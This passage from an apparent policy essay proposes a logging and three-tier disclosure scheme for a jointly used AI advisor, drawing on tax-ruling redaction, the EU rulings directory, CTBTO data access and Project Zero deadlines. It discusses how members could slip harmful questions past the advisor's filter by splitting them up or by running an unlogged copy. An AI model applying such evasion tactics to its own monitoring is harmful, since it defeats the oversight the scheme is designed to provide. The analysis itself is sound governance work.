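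MELLODDY shows that competitors will train a model together if each can keep its data in-house. On similar terms, B could contribute records of grid failures and C data from past bond sales. But the drug companies were protecting their data from one another and didn't need to check whether a partner was planning to harm them, so their success is weak evidence that the members would accept the checks on their questions.

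### What a valid proof can miss

A proof that the filter ran doesn't show that it classified the question correctly. Any dangerous question that the filter missed would still have a valid proof. So the members would have to test the filter regularly on questions whose correct classification they already knew.

To catch a blockade plan that A had split into innocent-looking questions, the filter would have to read A's earlier questions too, and proving that it had done so would take a lot of computation. A thousand questions and answers of 500 tokens each come to half a million tokens. At the speed Solberg measured on his longest text, one proof covering them all would take more than three hours on a single GPU, and the actual time would be longer because part of the work grows with the square of the length. The trusted hardware could run the same check without a proof. The check would also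 have to compare questions from different members, since an ally of A could ask some of them.

Timing and volume also remain visible, so bidders who saw the log could still learn C's habits before an auction. Message length can reveal information too, so Frankle and colleagues recommend padding every message to the same size. They also warn against publishing totals too often, because people could match them with particular events. To hide the volume, every member could post the same number of entries each day, most of them blank, with a proof that each entry was either blank or had passed the filter. Blank entries use less computing than decoy questions because the advisor doesn't have to answer them. The host could still tell blank entries from real questions by how hard the processors were working, unless the processors also ran dummy calculations.

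The log also can't show what never entered it. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that a police agency and a company could agree to post nothing at all. They rely on judges to demand the missing records when the data turn up as evidence in a trial. But if the advisor's operator ran a second, unlogged copy of the system for A, A's blockade plan would never have to appear in court, so the members would have to find the copy by inspecting the operator's machines.

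## What could be released late, in part or to some members only?

Cryptography can keep an entry in the query log secret for as long as the members like, but the members still have to decide which entries to release, to whom and when. Tax offices, nuclear test monitors and software researchers already use rules that fall between full openness and full confidentiality.

### Tax rulings with the names removed

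A company planning an unusual deal can ask the US federal tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), how it will tax the deal. The reply, called a private letter ruling, resembles a joint advisor's answer because it responds to one party's question and often describes that party's plans.

Until 1976 the IRS generally kept these rulings from the public. Tax lawyers saw the ones their own clients received, so large firms could build up collections that smaller rivals lacked. People who wanted to read the rulings sued under the freedom of information law, and Congress then added section 6110 to the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code*, which opens most rulings to the public. The procedure has five steps:

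1. The IRS removes names and other identifying details, trade secrets, classified information and four other kinds of material. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it adds substitutes where readers need them to follow the legal reasoning.
2. It sends the taxpayer a copy with the proposed deletions marked.
3. A taxpayer who wants more removed must first complain to the IRS, and can then go to the Tax Court, anonymously if appropriate. The deadline is 60 days after the IRS mailed its notice.
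4. The IRS publishes the text 75 to 90 days after the notice. If the deal is still unfinished, the taxpayer can get up to 90 more days, and another 180 for good cause. A ruling can therefore stay closed for 360 days, or longer during a court case.
5. Anyone else can sue to see more of the text. In that case, whoever wants to keep it secret has to justify the secrecy.

To guard against favouritism, Congress also requires that if an outsider contacts the IRS about a pending ruling, the published version show the date and what kind of person made contact. Anyone has three years to ask a court for the taxpayer's name, and the court must reveal it if the evidence reasonably suggests impropriety or undue influence. A joint advisor's members could adopt the same rule, so that a question stayed anonymous unless someone had put pressure on the advisor's operators.

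Removing names protects a taxpayer only if readers can't guess who it is. The IRS therefore considers which community might recognise the taxpayer. For a steel company, that community is all steel producers, and if the company is buying land for a plant, it may also include people living nearby. Among three governments, removing names hides very little, so this method suits public release better than sharing among members. The public could read A's vaccine design without learning which government had asked for it.

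In 1999 Congress exempted advance pricing agreements from this procedure because they were too sensitive. In these agreements, a multinational company and a tax office settle how the company will price trade between its own subsidiaries. EU governments share summaries of such agreements with one another but not with the public.

### A directory that few people read

*Council Directive (EU) 2015/2376* (2015) created a central directory of tax rulings on cross-border business. Each government uploads the company's name, the dates, any pricing method, and a summary in general terms that leaves out trade secrets. The other governments can read all of this and request the full ruling. The European Commission runs the directory but, unlike the governments, may not see the names or summaries.

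Previously, each government decided which neighbours to tell about a ruling, and they exchanged virtually no information about these rulings before 2016, according to the European Court of Auditors. A government had little reason to tell a neighbour about a ruling that drew profits out of the neighbour's country. If A could choose which of its answers to share, B and C should expect to hear very little about blockades.

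Compulsory sharing filled the directory but didn't ensure that anyone used it. The auditors visited Cyprus, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain and examined 10 entries in each. Tax offices had matched 36 of the 50 entries to taxpayers but had followed up only two. None of the five countries systematically searched the directory for suspicious rulings. Some summaries had so little detail that officials couldn't tell when to request the full text or show that they needed it.

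Tax offices made much better use of information that another government had selected and sent them. The auditors examined 50 of these items and found that the recipients had reviewed and followed up all of them. The senders had already chosen items that looked relevant, so the comparison isn't fair. But it suggests that B would be more likely to notice a question about its ports if the system sent it directly to B than if B had to find it among thousands of others. The EU directory offers some of this benefit because each entry lists the other countries it is likely to affect.

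Governments have since made more use of the tax data they exchange, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). But summaries of rulings still lack detail, and governments don't effectively track what they achieve with the data. The European Court of Auditors (2024) also found that five countries made little use of a related exchange about potentially harmful tax arrangements.

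The directory may still deter governments from granting overly generous rulings, but a count of follow-ups would not measure that effect. An open record could also deter A, but only while A believed B and C were reading it.

### Full data for every member

Members of the nuclear test-ban system get much more than summaries. The treaty banning nuclear tests has not entered into force, but its organisation, the CTBTO, already collects data from more than 300 facilities that monitor for signs of explosions. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, every signatory has a right to all the data, both raw and analysed, and makes its own final judgement about a suspicious event. Signatories therefore don't have to take an accusation on trust, as B and C would if inspectors announced that A had broken a rule without releasing the question.

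A right to the data is little use to a government that can't interpret them. The CTBTO runs a programme to help all 187 signatories access and analyse the data (CTBTO, 2026). It sets up secure accounts, installs equipment and trains staff, with particular attention to the least developed countries and small island states. A joint advisor's members would need less technical help, because the advisor could explain its own answers, but each would still need people who could question those explanations.

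Outside researchers get narrower access. CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors* (2022) limits them to the data they need for a study, allows at most three named people to request it, and forbids them to pass it on. They may publish their findings but not the raw data, and they don't get analyses of specific verification cases. A's vaccine design could go to outside experts on similar terms if the members wanted it checked before making it public.

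The comparison with a joint advisor works well for questions about disease or the climate, but poorly for questions about a member's own affairs. B's grid survey is about B itself, while a record of tremors reveals little about the country that hosts the instrument.

### Ninety days to fix a flaw

Software researchers have the most experience with delayed release. A researcher who finds a security flaw usually tells the maker privately, so the maker can fix it before attackers find out. For more than a decade, Google's researchers let makers decide when to publish. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding such flaws, describes the deadlines it uses instead.

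| Situation | When the details become public |
|---|---|
| The maker releases a fix within 90 days | 30 days after the fix |
| The maker commits to a fix within 14 days of the deadline | Day 120 at the latest |
| The maker has no fix and none is due soon | Day 90 |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | The maker has 7 days instead of 90 |

By July 2025, makers had fixed 95.5 per cent of 2,131 flaws within Google's deadline. Google had extended the deadline in only 10 cases, including the computer processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. It lists a period of 216 days for those two. These are Google's own figures, and they don't show how many flaws makers would have fixed without a deadline. But Google saw one maker respond 40 per cent faster over seven years.

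Google normally refuses to show reports of flaws early to other affected organisations. When people shared reports under an embargo, it saw a higher risk of leaks, slower repairs and inconsistent choices about whom to include. Under a policy announced in July 2025 (Willis, 2025), Google now names the maker and product and gives the date the deadline expires within about a week of reporting a flaw, but keeps the flaw itself secret.

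AI has made even short delays harder to maintain. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that AI turned a published repair into a working attack in half an hour, a task that used to take experienced people days. It also describes a five-day embargo that a researcher agreed on with distributors of the Linux operating system. Others who had independently found the same flaw broke the embargo within hours. According to Security Boulevard's *U.S. Officials Consider Three-Day Patch Rule in Wake of Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), US officials considered giving government agencies three days instead of two weeks to repair flaws that attackers were using. Google still gave makers 90 days to repair flaws in November 2026, according to Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*.

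These deadlines would suit the flaw that the advisor found in software A, B and C all use, because the maker can repair it for everyone. They would be dangerous for the rest of B's survey. If B needs three years to get spare transformers, the pressure of a 90-day deadline wouldn't get them there in time. Google also argues that publishing an unrepaired flaw does little harm because an attacker usually needs several. That argument wouldn't apply to B's survey, which would list all the weak points together.

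### Three tiers for safety institutes

Some governments run institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes three tiers for what the British and American institutes should share with the others.

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Testing standards, definitions of AI incidents, lessons about running an institute |
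| Decide case by case | Forecasts of AI capabilities, detailed testing methods, results for released models |
| Withhold, or share only with a trusted ally | Results for unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, model weights |

Before sharing information, officials ask whether it could include sensitive company information, and whether a leak could help somebody build more capable AI or threaten national security. They share the information if both answers are clearly no, decide case by case if the answer is unclear, and lean towards withholding it if either answer is yes.

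An item can also change tier. Test results for an unreleased model belong in the most restricted tier, but move to the middle one when the company releases the model. Google's rule is similar, since publication follows the repair. Both rules are more flexible than a fixed date because they tie disclosure to an event that makes it less harmful.

Thurnherr expects the scheme to need frequent revision and acknowledges that many categories are too broad to give a clear result. No institute is known to have tried it. The scheme also leaves the decision to whoever holds the information, as EU governments did before they had their directory. A joint advisor's members would need someone besides the holder to have a say in it.

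### A tier system for the joint advisor

The members could combine these rules into a system with three tiers.

| Tier | What belongs in it | What other members see at once | When they see the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Knowledge useful to everyone, and any question about coercing or attacking somebody else | The question and answer | At once |
| Timed | The asker's own commercial plans and bargaining positions | Who asked, when, and the general subject | 30 days after a named event, or after a year if that comes first |
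| Sealed | The asker's own weak points, and technical details that could help somebody make a weapon | Who asked, when, and the general subject | When the danger has passed |

The advisor would refuse direct requests for weapon designs. The Sealed tier covers dangerous details, such as how a virus might escape a vaccine, that turn up in answers to legitimate questions. The Timed tier delays release by at most one year, much less than the five years the Federal Reserve waits to publish its transcripts, because the other members need the text in time to act on it.

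The members would assign tiers as follows:

1. The asker proposes a tier before it receives an answer. A filter approved by all the members reads the question and chooses one too. If the two choices match, that tier applies. The filter checks the answer as well, and can put part of it in a different tier.
2. If the choices differ, an inspector from a non-member country reads the question and decides within three days.
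3. If the inspector doesn't decide in time, the asker can accept the more open of the two tiers or withdraw the question. The log shows a withdrawal but not the text.
4. The asker can appeal to three judges from non-member countries, who have 14 days to rule. It gets no answer in the meantime, so it can't gain by stalling. Other members can appeal later to see more of a closed entry, and whoever wants it to stay closed has to justify that.
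5. If the judges find that a member deliberately misdescribed a question, they move it to the correct tier, and the member loses the use of the Timed and Sealed tiers for a year. After an honest mistake, they only move the entry.

The default in the third step favours openness, but an inspector's delay doesn't cause anyone's secret to be released. Euratom's default favours secrecy, since the highest security grade that any state requests applies to all of them.

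The penalty has to be large enough to deter misdescription. Suppose A would gain 10 by misdescribing its blockade question and lose 20 if it were shut out of the closed tiers for a year. By the formula for deterrence, A will be honest only if its chance of being caught is above one third. The penalty might also push A towards its private systems, which would reduce A's loss.

The members also need a rule for ending secrecy. To keep its survey sealed, B would have to apply every year and show which weak points remained. If it didn't apply, the survey would move to the Timed tier and open a year later. Weapon details would stay closed unless the judges decided to release them, because releasing them by mistake could endanger everyone. Everything else, including withdrawn questions, would open to the members after ten years unless the judges found that it could still do serious harm.

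### The four questions over ten years

A's vaccine design goes into the Open tier, together with a test for new variants. The filter seals the analysis of how the virus might escape the vaccine, and only the inspectors and a few cleared scientists in A's laboratory may read it. B and C see a notice that a sealed biology entry exists, but the notice doesn't name the virus.

B's survey has two parts. The list of substations without spare parts goes into the Sealed tier. Disclosure of the flaw in the shared software follows Google's timetable, so the software's maker gets a report immediately, A and C learn the product's name within a week, and they get the details after the repair or on day 90.

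C's reserve price goes into the Timed tier, with the auction as the named event. C also posts a cryptographic commitment, so A and B can later check that it hasn't changed the price.

Member A describes its blockade question as commercial and proposes the Timed tier. The filter assigns it to the Open tier because the answer would help A coerce another country, and the inspector agrees. A now has to share the question, withdraw it or take it to a private system.

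| Question | Day one | After a year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's vaccine | A, B and C have the design and the test. Only A can read the sealed analysis. | No change. | B and C get the analysis only if the judges release it. |
| B's grid survey | B has the whole survey. A and C know that B asked about energy. | A and C also have the details of the software flaw. | A and C can read about the weak points B has repaired, but not the others. |
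| C's reserve price | C has the price. A and B know that C asked about public finance. | A and B have the question and the price. | No change. |
| A's blockade, if A shares it | A, B and C have the question and answer. | No change. | No change. |
| A's blockade, if A withdraws it | A has no answer. B and C know that A withdrew a question. | No change, unless the inspectors have raised an alarm. | B and C can read the question. |
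| A's blockade, if A uses a private system | A has a private answer. B and C know at most that A withdrew a question. | No change, unless they find out in another way. | The same, apart from the text of any withdrawn question. |

This arrangement carries a risk for C, because C will sell bonds again and anyone who obtained several of its old reserve prices could work out how it sets them. The arrangement would protect B better than the treaties of CERN, ITER, ESA or Euratom would.

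### How the tiers could fail

Officials and filters tend to withhold too much, because people notice a harmful release but rarely notice when a useful answer is withheld. American tax law gives officials a similar incentive. A taxpayer can claim at least $1,000 if the IRS deliberately fails to delete protected information, but someone who wins the release of needlessly deleted text gets no damages. If the advisor's filter learned from complaints, it would probably withhold more every year.

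Yearly renewal would help, but it could overwhelm the inspectors. If members sealed 10 per cent of 10,000 questions a day, they would add 365,000 entries a year. The founders could instead limit each member to, say, 200 sealed entries at a time. B would have to choose which weak points most needed protection. Once it reached the limit, it would have to open an old entry or repair a weak point before it could seal another. The limit would be hard on a member with an unusually fragile grid, so the judges would need the power to raise it.

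Members will also try to fit their questions into whichever category gets the most privacy. The EU directory originally left out rulings that concerned only private individuals, and the European Parliament complained that very rich people were using the gap to avoid tax. Governments have since agreed to exchange those rulings too. Similarly, A could split its blockade plan into questions about insurance, freight and fuel, and describe them all as commercial.

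The filter therefore has to assess the text itself, not A's description of it, and the inspectors' software has to search all the closed entries together. If these checks miss the plan, B and C can still read A's commercial questions within a year and look for a pattern. That would expose a plan that took several years, but a blockade could be over before they saw the questions. To catch fast-moving plans, the members would depend almost entirely on the inspectors.

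A one-year delay could be too long for another reason. Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models lag the best closed models by four months. If the joint advisor is no better than those closed models, an attacker might soon get some of its answers from a downloadable model, while members that hadn't thought to ask would remain unprepared.

Every three months, the inspectors could put each closed question to the best downloadable model, running on their own machines. If the model gave much the same answer from public information, secrecy would no longer protect much, and the entry could be released early. B's survey would stay closed, because the model wouldn't have B's wiring diagrams. Weapon details would need a separate decision, because releasing them could still draw attention to them.

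Better AI can also make a delay too short. In ten years, a system might combine an old survey of B's grid with satellite pictures to find the grid's current weak points. Before the judges open an old entry, they should therefore test whether the AI available at the time could use it to do harm.

The hardest objection is that closed tiers bring back the secret advantage that an open record was meant to prevent. Suppose A asks how to keep its ports and fuel depots working under attack. The question belongs in the Sealed tier because it concerns A's own weak points. But A would also need the answer if it planned to blockade a rival and expected retaliation. In that case, the tier that protects B's grid would also hide part of A's war plan.

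The best reply is that the tiers limit this advantage in three ways. First, B and C can ask the same question about their own ports and get equally good advice. Second, they can see how often A seals questions about defence, so if A normally seals five a month and suddenly seals 40, they can ask the inspectors to investigate. A could disguise the increase by sealing harmless questions every month, but these would use up its 200 places. Third, the inspectors can read the sealed entries, although they may not be able to tell a cautious government from an aggressive one.

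A would still have some advantage, because knowing that its ports can withstand an attack is more useful to a country with a large navy. The members could remove that advantage by abolishing the Sealed tier for weak points. But B would then have good reason to take its grid survey to a private system, and A could do the same with its port questions.
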